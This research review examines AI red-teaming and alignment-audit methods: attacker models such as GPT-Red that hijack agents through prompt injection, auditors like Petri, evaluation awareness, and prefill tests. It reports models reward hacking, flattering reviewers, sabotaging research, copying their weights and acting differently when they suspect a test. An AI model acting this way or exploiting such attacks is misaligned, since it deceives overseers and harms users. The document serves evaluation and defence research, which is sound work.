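
Models with safety training typically refuse to help with red teaming, so before measuring the effect of capability, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Their curve therefore shows the effect of capability among models that don't refuse. A red team that uses a closed model usually can't retrain it this way, and the most capable generator available may refuse to write the attacks the team needs.

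Refusals are a problem mainly because they tend to cluster by subject. If they were random, the team could simply ask for more items. Even in a role-playing game, Claude targets declined to rule on 43 items, mostly about the Medicine skill, while no other family's models refused any. Chen and colleagues left those items out of the affected models' scores, and there were too few to matter. Those refusals came from targets, but a generator that refuses by subject would leave a gap in the benchmark for every target.

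Suppose a team plans 100 attacks about scams and 100 about malware, and the generator refuses to write any about malware:

| | Fails on scams | Fails on malware | Rate on the planned test | Rate on the test as built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 30% | 2% | 16% | 30% |
| Target B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Target A would have scored as safer than target B on the planned test, but it scores as less safe on the test the team can build. Neither target has changed or reacted to the generator's style.

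The bias may depend on model family. If the generator and target A had similar safety training, the generator may refuse to write about malware for the same reason that A refuses to help with it. The missing items are then the ones A would have resisted best, so A's attack success rate goes up. Someone comparing the two targets could mistake this for an own-family effect. The bias can also make a target look safer than it is. A model that refuses to write malware when a user asks may still obey an instruction about malware in a planted document, and a generator that won't write such documents would hide this weakness.

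When a generator refuses to write an attack, there is no good way to score the missing item. Counting it as a failed attack makes the target look safe on a subject that nobody tested, while dropping it changes what the overall rate measures. A second generator can fill the gap, but if its malware attacks are stronger than the first generator's scam attacks, malware will look like the target's bigger weakness. A generator may also write something tame instead of refusing, which is harder to notice because the benchmark still has the right number of items on every subject.

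### Training a model to attack

A team can also train a model specifically to write attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that already had ordinary safety training. A much larger Qwen model turned each goal, such as getting the target to insult someone, into many specific assignments and a marking scheme. Qwen3-8B then wrote attacks, a target answered them, and a judge applied the marking scheme. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack.

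Most of the 15 training goals were kinds of toxic language. The best attacker succeeded on these 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. The researchers also held back six goals, all related to code, such as getting the target to import software packages that don't exist. On these new goals, the same attacker succeeded 29.35% of the time and the untrained model 20.87%. Training raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on the training goals and about 8 on the new ones.

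Some of that difference comes from how the attacks were scored. A language model judged attacks on familiar goals, using the same kind of marking scheme as in training, while fixed programs checked attacks on new goals. On some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had distorted the goal in the assignments, so the attackers were aiming at something the program didn't check for. But some of the drop looks real, because success on several new goals peaked early and then declined as training on the familiar goals continued. A red team that buys or borrows a trained attacker should therefore test it on its own goals before relying on it.

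The researchers trained separate attackers against Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B, then tested them on Qwen3-8B and Gemma. On the familiar goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, but this pattern didn't hold for the new goals. The attacker that did best on the new goals, at 37.8%, started from Qwen3-8B and was trained against that same model.

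This could reflect an advantage to using one's own model, but a simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B was the easiest of the three targets to break. An attacker learns mostly from its successes, so an easier target gives it more to learn from. If that is the explanation, Qwen3-8B would have been the best target for training an attacker from any family. Separating the two explanations would require training a second attacker, say one based on Gemma, against the same three targets.

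### Variety

Padmakumar and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of successful attacks and found that those from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. An extra reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

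OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) described automated red-teamers that either repeated known strategies or came up with new attacks that didn't work. The problem has persisted with stronger models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming platform for AI agents, without human guidance, an attacker built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a small set of templates.

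Repetition among the attacks does little harm if the aim is only to show that a target can fail. It matters more when the aim is to measure a success rate, because 500 versions of one trick mostly test for one weakness. A developer that happens to have fixed that weakness will get an excellent score, even if a dozen other tricks that the generator never produced would work on its model.

### The case for using one's own model

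OpenAI has gone furthest against the common advice. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models through *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when a target fails, and a target earns one by resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task. Like OpenAI's earlier email-writing attacker, GPT-Red can try out drafts before submitting an attack. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

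When the researchers trained the attacker against only one target, it often ended up producing a narrow class of attacks. Using many targets encouraged it to find weaknesses particular to each. They trained an early version against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for one target on the other eight. Some of the attacks didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual targets even among one developer's models.

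Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with other attackers against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents through the material those agents read. An ordinary GPT-5.5 prompted to attack did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had a single attempt and no access to the target. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did best. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

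GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, probably including GPT-5.1, which gave it practice the human red-teamers lacked. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try. A second test compares GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 more cleanly. Both attackers had the same tools and tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

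Neither test included an attacker that had the same training but came from another developer, so they can't show that GPT-Red benefits from being a GPT model. Much of its advantage seems to come from OpenAI's access to its own models. OpenAI can retrain them, has internal versions that don't refuse, and can let an attacker query a target many times and see the probability the target assigned to each token. An outside team that paid to use GPT-5.5 to attack GPT-5.1 would have a generator from the same family, but few of these advantages.

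It is unclear whether GPT-Red would succeed against other developers' models. All the target models that Wallace and colleagues name in the body of their paper are OpenAI's. They also tested GPT-Red on an agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, but they don't say which model the agent uses. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its aims against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. Outside researchers can't test GPT-Red on other models because OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

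### Finding weaknesses and comparing models

A developer that wants to fix its own model needs to find as many real failures as possible, so it doesn't matter if the attacks suit that model unusually well. But such attacks make comparisons between models less accurate.

Suppose targets A and B each have 50 weaknesses. A generator tuned on A finds 40 of A's weaknesses and 10 of B's, while a generator tuned on neither finds 20 of each. The first is more useful to A's developer because it finds twice as many of A's weaknesses. But it would make A look four times as vulnerable as B, so the second is better for comparing the targets because it correctly shows them to be equally vulnerable.

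Once a developer has trained a model on the attacks, the error can change direction. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that arrive in a chat message. If OpenAI published those attacks as a benchmark, GPT-5.6 would probably look safer than an equally robust rival that hadn't been trained on similar attacks. Some of the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition; the one apparent success was a grading error. But it's much harder to say how GPT-5.6 compares with other developers' models, since these tests didn't include them.

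The bias from tuning may also not show in the final ranking. The attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tuned its attacks on GPT-5.1. When the researchers tried these on other models, planted attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4% against GPT-5.2, 35.9% against GPT-5.4, 5.5% against Claude Sonnet and 4.0% against Claude Opus. Gemini's higher rate doesn't rule out a bias against the GPT models, because Gemini 3 Pro was also the only model that obeyed openly malicious requests and may just be easier to attack. The GPT models might have failed less often if the attacker had tuned on Gemini instead. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI had also been using forerunners of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, which could have made the newer GPT models harder to break than GPT-5.1.

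A generator used to compare targets should therefore not be tuned on just one of them, but it still has to be strong. Suppose two targets have the same exam score and the same $k$ of 1.65, but one has a $b$ of 1.52 and the other, which is safer, has a $b$ of 0.5. An attacker as capable as the targets would succeed against them 82% and 62% of the time, a difference that 200 attacks on each would easily reveal. A much weaker attacker, at a gap of −3.5, would succeed 1.4% and 0.5% of the time. In 200 attacks on each, that is about three successes and one, too few to tell the targets apart.

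## Does an outside generator make the target less likely to suspect a test?

Even a strong attack can give a misleading score if the target suspects a test. An outside generator might prevent that suspicion if it comes from text that sounds like the target's own model family. No published experiment has compared suspicion under same-family and other-family auditors with everything else held fixed. The nearest evidence suggests that the scenario and how well the auditor simulates it matter much more than the auditor's family.

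The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. A judge found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the safety scores are too high or too low.

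### How an auditor builds a scenario

In Petri, a *seed instruction* is the researcher's description of the situation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the target advises clients at a wealth-management firm. The auditor sets up the system prompt and the tools, including one for reading files, then writes a message from a partner at the firm asking for portfolio recommendations. The client files don't exist, so when the target opens them, the auditor makes up their contents. In these files, the target reads that from tomorrow the system will steer all clients towards risky investments to raise fees. The target responds or calls another tool, and the auditor writes the next message or result, until the auditor ends the audit or runs out of turns.

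In the holiday email example, the generator wrote a single message. Here it writes everything the target reads except the target's own replies, so a recognisable style or an ordinary mistake has many more chances to show. Early versions of the auditor gave tools vague names such as "analyze_documents", and the messages in one published transcript were dated 2024, which a more recently trained model could recognise as out of date. An auditor from any model family could make these mistakes.

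### Three ways to measure suspicion

The simplest way to measure suspicion is to have a judge search the target's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

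An audit's suspicion score depends on how the evaluator treats rollbacks. Suppose the target says it suspects a test, the auditor rolls the conversation back and tries again, and this time the target doesn't mention a test. The audit scores 1 if suspicion in any branch counts, 0 if only the last branch counts, and 0.5 if the evaluator averages over branches. An auditor that rolls back more often can therefore seem more realistic on the last-branch measure just because it had more attempts.

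A target may also suspect a test without saying so. Evaluators can check by loading the finished conversation into its context and asking whether it was a test. But some models also say yes about real conversations. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) favors a measure called the *realism win rate*. A judge reads an audit transcript next to a real one and says which is more realistic. If the audit wins 8 of 25 comparisons, its win rate is 32%. A judge that couldn't tell audits from real conversations would give them about 50%. The paper treats the suspicion a target voices as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and the win rate as closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a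 test when asked may not be thinking about it otherwise.

However, the win rate depends heavily on how the transcripts are shown to the judge. In a small test with ten audits, Sonnet 4.5 judged the same audits more realistic when they came second in the pair, by 30 to 43 percentage points. For Opus 4.5 the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for this, but not for the effect of using pairs. When the same two judges scored each transcript alone, no audit scored higher than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, audits still won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found cases where the judge's preferences were circular. The level of a win rate therefore means little by itself. A large rise with the same judge and the same real transcripts is better evidence, because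 the judge's biases should affect both win rates similarly.

### Suspicious tasks and careless simulations

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of suspicion. *Task-driven* awareness comes from the task the target is given, such as work in which it could sabotage safety research. *Environment-driven* awareness comes from how the auditor simulates the scenario, such as using an implausible user or a fake-looking tool result.

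To separate the two, they took ordinary coding tasks that staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An auditor then simulated the same tasks, using a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's. When the models tried to pick out the simulated transcript from a pair, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. All the models tested this way found the simulated transcripts easier to spot in the sabotage scenarios, even though the auditor and tools were the same.

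The auditor in these tests was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the targets were Claude models. The targets were looking for signs of a test, but text from their own model family wasn't a reliable one. An auditor from the target's family therefore doesn't necessarily reveal the test, at least in routine coding work.

Kissane and colleagues found that better simulation does little to raise the win rate when the task is strange enough. In one scenario, the target learns that its developer is about to shut it down and has a chance to prevent this. Using real system prompts, tools and code left the win rate close to zero. Rewriting the seed instruction to make the story more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

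Some real conversations look like tests too. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so model families differ in what they flag as a test. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task isn't always a problem, because if the task would also make the target suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to its real behaviour. Either way, changing the generator won't reduce this suspicion, because the task stays the same.

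### What made audits more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove the avoidable cues. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it is too implausible. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the revised seeds reduced how often the target voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative falls, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 30% of audits would still do so in about 16%. The two measures seem to overlap only a little, since removing entirely separate cues would give a combined fall of about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628).

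Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunity to act because it was now less obvious, so a lower rate of bad behaviour in a more realistic audit isn't necessarily evidence of a safer model.

Other researchers gave the auditor real material or more time to revise:

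| Change | Auditor | Target | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Repeated critique and revision | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Repeated critique and revision | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Repeated critique and revision | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Repeated critique and revision | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
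| Continuing a real session | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Three models | 29% | 42% |

(The studies used different judges and real transcripts, so the levels aren't comparable between them.)

The first row is the result from Kissane and colleagues mentioned earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge throughout, so the rise didn't depend on a change of model. With real material, the judge was much less likely to cite "too clean" as its reason for recognising an audit. It was slightly more likely to mention inconsistent tool results, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

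The next four rows come from Ahlqvist and colleagues. For each action, the auditor wrote four drafts and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. Another copy of the target then compared the results in pairs and chose the one that seemed most like real use. Spending similar computing power on longer audits with more branches was less effective. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique and revision on the same comparisons.

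This method lets the target influence the text, which is the opposite of using an outside generator. It also makes the win rates somewhat circular, since the same model chose the drafts and acted as judge. But spoken suspicion, which other models scored, also fell, most clearly for the Claude targets. In a variant with 11 rounds of revision and Opus 4.7 as auditor, Sonnet 4.6's average score for spoken suspicion fell from 13% of the scale to 2%.

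The revised audits also produced different behaviour. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt said so and the user immediately asked for a drug. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the revised audit, the system prompt read like normal shop software. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, then stopped a turn later and said it should have refused from the start. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in the revised audit as well. The comparison can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 was less suspicious or just slower to notice the harm.

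Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had the auditor invent much less. They cut real coding sessions off partway through and had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue them for up to three exchanges. These audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the complete real sessions and 29% for audits the same auditor built from scratch. In 900 audits, no target said outright that it was in a test, and only five said anything that suggested it might be. The disadvantage is again that some targets never came across the opportunity to misbehave.

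More natural user messages helped surprisingly little. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real user messages to imitate, with no substantial gain. In a companion experiment, the auditor could have a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, write the user's messages, since base models sound less like chatbots. The win rate rose from 23% to 47% for the opening message but didn't improve for whole audits. The judge cited unrealistic users less often, but it still flagged the harmful topics and the overly neat storylines. This matters for the choice of generator because one would expect a model family's style to show most in how it words messages.

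### Looking for an own-family effect

Anthropic ran Petri 2.0 on ten targets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. Comparing the two auditors could have been useful, but the published text gives no results by auditor. An average over both can't show whether a target suspects a test more often when the auditor is from its own family. If a Claude target voiced suspicion in 30% of audits by the Claude auditor and 10% of those by the GPT auditor, the average would be 20%, the same as if the rate were 20% with both. Separate figures for that target wouldn't be enough either, since the Claude auditor might be less realistic with every target.

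The original Petri trial used five auditors, and Anthropic noticed that GPT-5 seemed better than the others at auditing Claude Sonnet models. That fits the common advice, but the trial measured the target's misbehaviour, not whether it suspected a test. Anthropic also wasn't confident that any auditor was better overall. With an earlier version of the auditor's prompt, o4-mini had drawn out much more misbehaviour than the rest.

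The starting win rates of Ahlqvist and colleagues don't suggest that text from a target's own family gives tests away. Sonnet 4.6, auditing itself, mistook the audit for the real conversation more often than GPT-5.5 did. Sonnet 4.6's starting rate was 10% when it audited itself and 12% when Opus 4.7 was the auditor, so there was no sign that its own text was much easier to spot than Opus 4.7's. The comparison across families is weak, though, because each target was its own judge, and GPT-5.5 may be better at spotting tests by any auditor.

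Lim and Neo speculate that audits might score lower when the target shares a model family with the auditor and judge. Their auditor and judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, and audits of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3.0 percentage points below the real sessions they continued, compared with 0.3 points for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But they also repeated the comparison with audits and real sessions cut to the same length, and the pattern disappears when those figures are averaged over the three scenarios. Audits of DeepSeek V4 Pro then score 0.4 points above the real sessions, and audits of GPT-5.6 Terra score 3.8 points below. Each figure is based on only ten sessions, so differences of this size are probably noise. The choice of real session accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates between audits, and the choice of target model accounted for 0.3%.

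*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 20 runs for each pair and condition. Grok auditing Grok was the only same-family pair. Three judges from other families scored how realistic each audit was and how badly the target behaved. The behaviours included *reward hacking*, here making a project's checks pass without doing the work, and *sycophancy*, here endorsing a faulty code change.

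If sharing a model family with the target makes no difference, the score for Grok auditing Grok should equal the score for Grok auditing DeepSeek plus the difference between the two targets' scores under the GPT auditor (Grok minus DeepSeek). For realism in the reward-hacking audits, that is 6.78 + (8.30 − 8.55) = 6.53.

| Average score, 1 to 10 | GPT audits DeepSeek | GPT audits Grok | Grok audits DeepSeek | Grok audits Grok | Expected for Grok on Grok |
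|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, reward-hacking audits | 8.55 | 8.30 | 6.78 | 6.25 | 6.53 |
| Realism, sycophancy audits | 8.73 | 8.67 | 8.15 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| Reward hacking | 1.68 | 1.70 | 3.85 | 4.78 | 3.87 |
| Sycophancy | 5.70 | 3.35 | 7.40 | 2.35 | 5.05 |

(These are the audits without extra material. The last column is a further calculation from the published averages.)

Pairing an auditor with a target from the same family had no consistent effect on realism. The same-family pair scored 0.28 points below expectation in one kind of audit and 0.29 above it in the other. The choice of auditor mattered more, with Grok's scenarios scoring about two points lower than GPT's in the reward-hacking audits. When Slater and colleagues gave both auditors a real codebase to work from, that gap shrank to 0.2 points with the DeepSeek target and 0.6 with the Grok target. Scores for spoken suspicion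 were mostly at the bottom of the scale in every condition, so we can't tell from them whether family matters.

Sycophancy is the exception. Grok endorsed faulty changes 2.7 points less often than expected when Grok was also the auditor. The gap was 4.6 points when the auditors had the codebase and 2.8 when they had transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. With 20 runs per pair, the margin of error is roughly two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

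This could be an own-family effect, but four pairs aren't enough to establish one. Grok's way of pressuring a reviewer might work especially well on DeepSeek, which would produce the same numbers. A DeepSeek auditor would help settle this by providing a second same-family pair. Suspicion doesn't seem to be the cause, since the judges found Grok's sycophancy audits of Grok quite realistic and the target rarely voiced suspicion.

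Slater and colleagues also tested harmful compliance, meaning whether the target would build something harmful as part of an ordinary task. That comparison failed because GPT-5.6's provider flagged the auditor's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them. The refusals occurred when the auditor had no extra material and when it had the transcripts, but not when it had the codebase, so refusals can depend on the material the auditor is given.

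The information given to the auditor also affected the target's behaviour more than the choice of auditor did. When GPT audited Grok, the reward-hacking score was 1.70. Replacing GPT with Grok as auditor raised it to 4.78. Keeping GPT but giving it the target's transcripts and the abstract of a paper on the same behaviour raised it to 6.12. The abstract alone produced most of that increase. The effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour to the auditor in different words.

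The choice of generator therefore affects suspicion mainly through how well the model simulates a real situation. In Kissane and colleagues' tests on routine coding tasks, Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5, although both are Claude models. The entropy differences suggest that a target might still find its own family's text unusually familiar, but none of these experiments tests whether that makes it suspicious. If the target keeps noticing the test, a red team has better reason to change the task or give the auditor real material than to switch to a generator from another family.

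## Which model should write text that is presented as the target's own words?

The target itself is probably the best model to write text that appears in its own earlier turns, given some of its ordinary replies to imitate. This reverses the usual advice, because those turns should be in the target's style. There is good evidence that some Claude models can detect another model's wording there when asked, but much less evidence that this changes what they do.

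### Why evaluators write the target's earlier turns

Evaluators put invented text in the target's turns because the behaviour they want to study is rare. Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding agent that has started copying its own weights to an outside server would continue. The team could run thousands of sessions without seeing an agent start, so it can instead write the first part of the session, present it as the agent's own history and see what the agent does next.

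If the agent stops, it may be well behaved, or it may have realised that it never took the earlier steps. A misaligned model could pass by stopping only when it recognises the history as fake. *Prefill awareness*, a target's ability to tell that such text is not its own, can therefore make the result misleading. Developers still rely on this kind of test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) lists susceptibility to prefill among the few measures on which the model did slightly worse than its predecessor.

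### A test with harmless preferences

A target that refuses to continue a sinister plan may be objecting to the plan rather than noticing that it didn't write it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with questions of taste, such as whether the target prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 of these questions and reworded each one seven times. The researchers kept a question for a target only if the target made the same choice all seven times. They also required at least 327 remaining questions per target, which left eight models: three Claude models, two Gemini models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences.

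The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the two options, in one of three places:

| Placement | What the target finds in its own turn | Share Opus 4.5 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A train of thought that breaks off mid-sentence | about 35% |
| Start of the answer | An opening of about 25 words that breaks off mid-sentence | 35% |
| Earlier turn | A complete answer, after which the user asks for a final choice | 9% |

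(These figures are for text that argued against the target's preference.)

They measured detection and resistance. *Detection* is whether the target, when asked afterwards, says that someone else inserted part of its text. The target had to answer without reasoning first. *Resistance* is whether the target's final choice differs from the position in the inserted text, as judged by GPT-5.

With text in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. This is the equal-weight average used earlier for self-recognition, here applied to inserted and untouched text. Opus 4.5 never flagged untouched text, so it was right about 100% of it, and the share of inserted text it flagged must satisfy

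$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share flagged} + 100\%) = 67.6\%,$$

which gives 35.2%. A score that sounds like being right two times in three therefore means that Opus 4.5 missed nearly two thirds of the inserted text and raised no false alarms. Four of the eight models scored close to 50%, the level of guessing.

### Noticing and resisting are different

Opus 4.5 resisted the text in its reasoning 48.6% of the time, more often than it flagged it. The two overlapped only partly:

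| | Resisted | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text | about 24% | 11% |
| Didn't flag it | 25% | about 40% |

In about half of the cases where Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference, it then said that all the text was its own. When the inserted text was at the start of the answer, the most common mismatch was that the model flagged the text but went along with it, which happened 28% of the time. Across all models, placements and directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

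Resistance depended mainly on what the text argued for. All eight models were far more likely to depart from text that contradicted their preference than from text that supported it. A model could do this without detecting the tampering, since one that prefers indie games already tends to recommend them.

A further test used 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as wanting more power. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it resisted, Opus 4.5 treated the inserted answer as its own mistake or complained that the question was loaded, and essentially never disowned the text. A target can abandon a bad course of action without recognizing the test, so high resistance alone is no reason to discard an evaluation.

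Detection also depends on how the evaluator asks. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy for text in its reasoning reached 96%. When the question didn't mention tampering, accuracy fell in every placement. Warning Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that some of its text might not be its own raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The warning also told the model not to let foreign text steer it, so some of the extra resistance may come from following that instruction rather than from awareness.

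### How much the author matters

Opus 4.5 had evidently written the text used in these main results. The researchers asked it to write, for example, the opening of an answer in favour of blockbusters, then inserted that opening into its turn. Opus 4.5 still disowned about a third of the openings. Using the target as the generator is therefore not enough, because what a model writes on request can differ from what it says when asked for its opinion.

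Opus 4.5's explanations suggest which features revealed that the text wasn't its own. When the text opened an answer, 77% of the explanations mentioned a voice that didn't sound right, and 57% mentioned experiences or tastes that Opus 4.5 said it doesn't have. When the text was in the reasoning, 97% mentioned an odd structure, mainly the visible marker that opened the reasoning, which Opus 4.5 rarely uses for casual questions. The test used that marker because outsiders can't write in a closed model's hidden reasoning. The explanations may not give the real cause of the verdicts, but the clues they mention don't depend on model family.

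A model's own words can also be out of place when they follow a different question from the one that prompted them. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct begin a description of haggis, then put its opening words after a request to think of any food. The model's predictions were less certain than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The model seems to settle on a topic before writing the first word, and an opening on another topic conflicts with that choice even if the model wrote it.

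To test authorship more directly, Wang and colleagues had four other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2) rewrite the target's text while keeping its arguments. Rewriting multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.5, that would raise a detection rate of 35% to roughly 70%. The odds didn't change for Gemini 3 Flash, and the remaining four models flagged too little text for a useful estimate.

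Rewriting had little consistent effect on resistance. It multiplied the odds of resistance by 0.6 to 1.6, depending on the target, while arguing against the target's preference multiplied them by 6.5 to 32. For a red team that scores behaviour, the content of the inserted text therefore matters far more than which model worded it.

The experiment provides limited evidence about model families because its odds ratios pool all four rewriters, one of which was a Claude model. For Claude targets, the ratios therefore compare the target's own wording with that of other models, including one from the same family. The experiment also had no control in which the target rewrote its own text, and rewriting can itself leave traces. In a separate experiment, several models judged paraphrased text slightly more suspicious than text taken directly from another model.

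Giving the writer good examples had a larger effect. The researchers showed each target five of its own ordinary replies and asked it to imitate them when writing the text to insert. Opus 4.5 then flagged 6% of the text inserted in its reasoning and none of the text inserted in the other two placements. For Sonnet 4.5, detection fell from 89% to 4% in the reasoning and from 66% to 3% at the start of the answer. Resistance fell too, but by less. The target was always the writer in this test, so it isn't clear how well another model would do with the same five replies.

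Some of the models that flagged almost nothing were still sensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of the text when it was in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% when it was in babyish internet slang. Qwen3-coder flagged only 4% even of the slang, so the writer's style may hardly matter for a target like that.

### Misleading clues in realistic transcripts

In a more realistic test, the target received a transcript of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or reading data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 500 transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether they looked realistic. After the target continued a transcript, the researchers asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said they weren't.

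This figure has no control for false positives. A fair control would use transcripts in which Opus 4.5 actually did something equally bad, and those are difficult to obtain. Suppose Opus 4.5 disowns bad conduct regardless of who wrote it, and would also reject 88% of the transcripts of its own misconduct. It would then be right about only 12% of its own transcripts, and its balanced accuracy would be (88% + 12%)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing. In that case, the 88% would reflect Opus 4.5's opinion of how it behaves rather than an ability to recognise its own writing.

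Controls are easy to find for harmless work, so the researchers also collected transcripts of six models fixing software bugs, using tools in simulated jobs, and chatting with users. The results depended heavily on the setting and on the wording of the question. With one wording, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the bug fixes and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. With another wording, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the bug fixes fell to 52%. When a Claude model was the target, the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models because they considered the text nearly identical to the target's. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the cases that would show whether text from a closely related model can pass as the target's own.

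One misleading clue was whether the work had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. After reading a successful session by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This resembles the quality heuristic, and it could distort a test of misbehaviour. The target may disown an invented history because it is full of blunders, so a generator that writes more competent histories would seem to imitate the target better.

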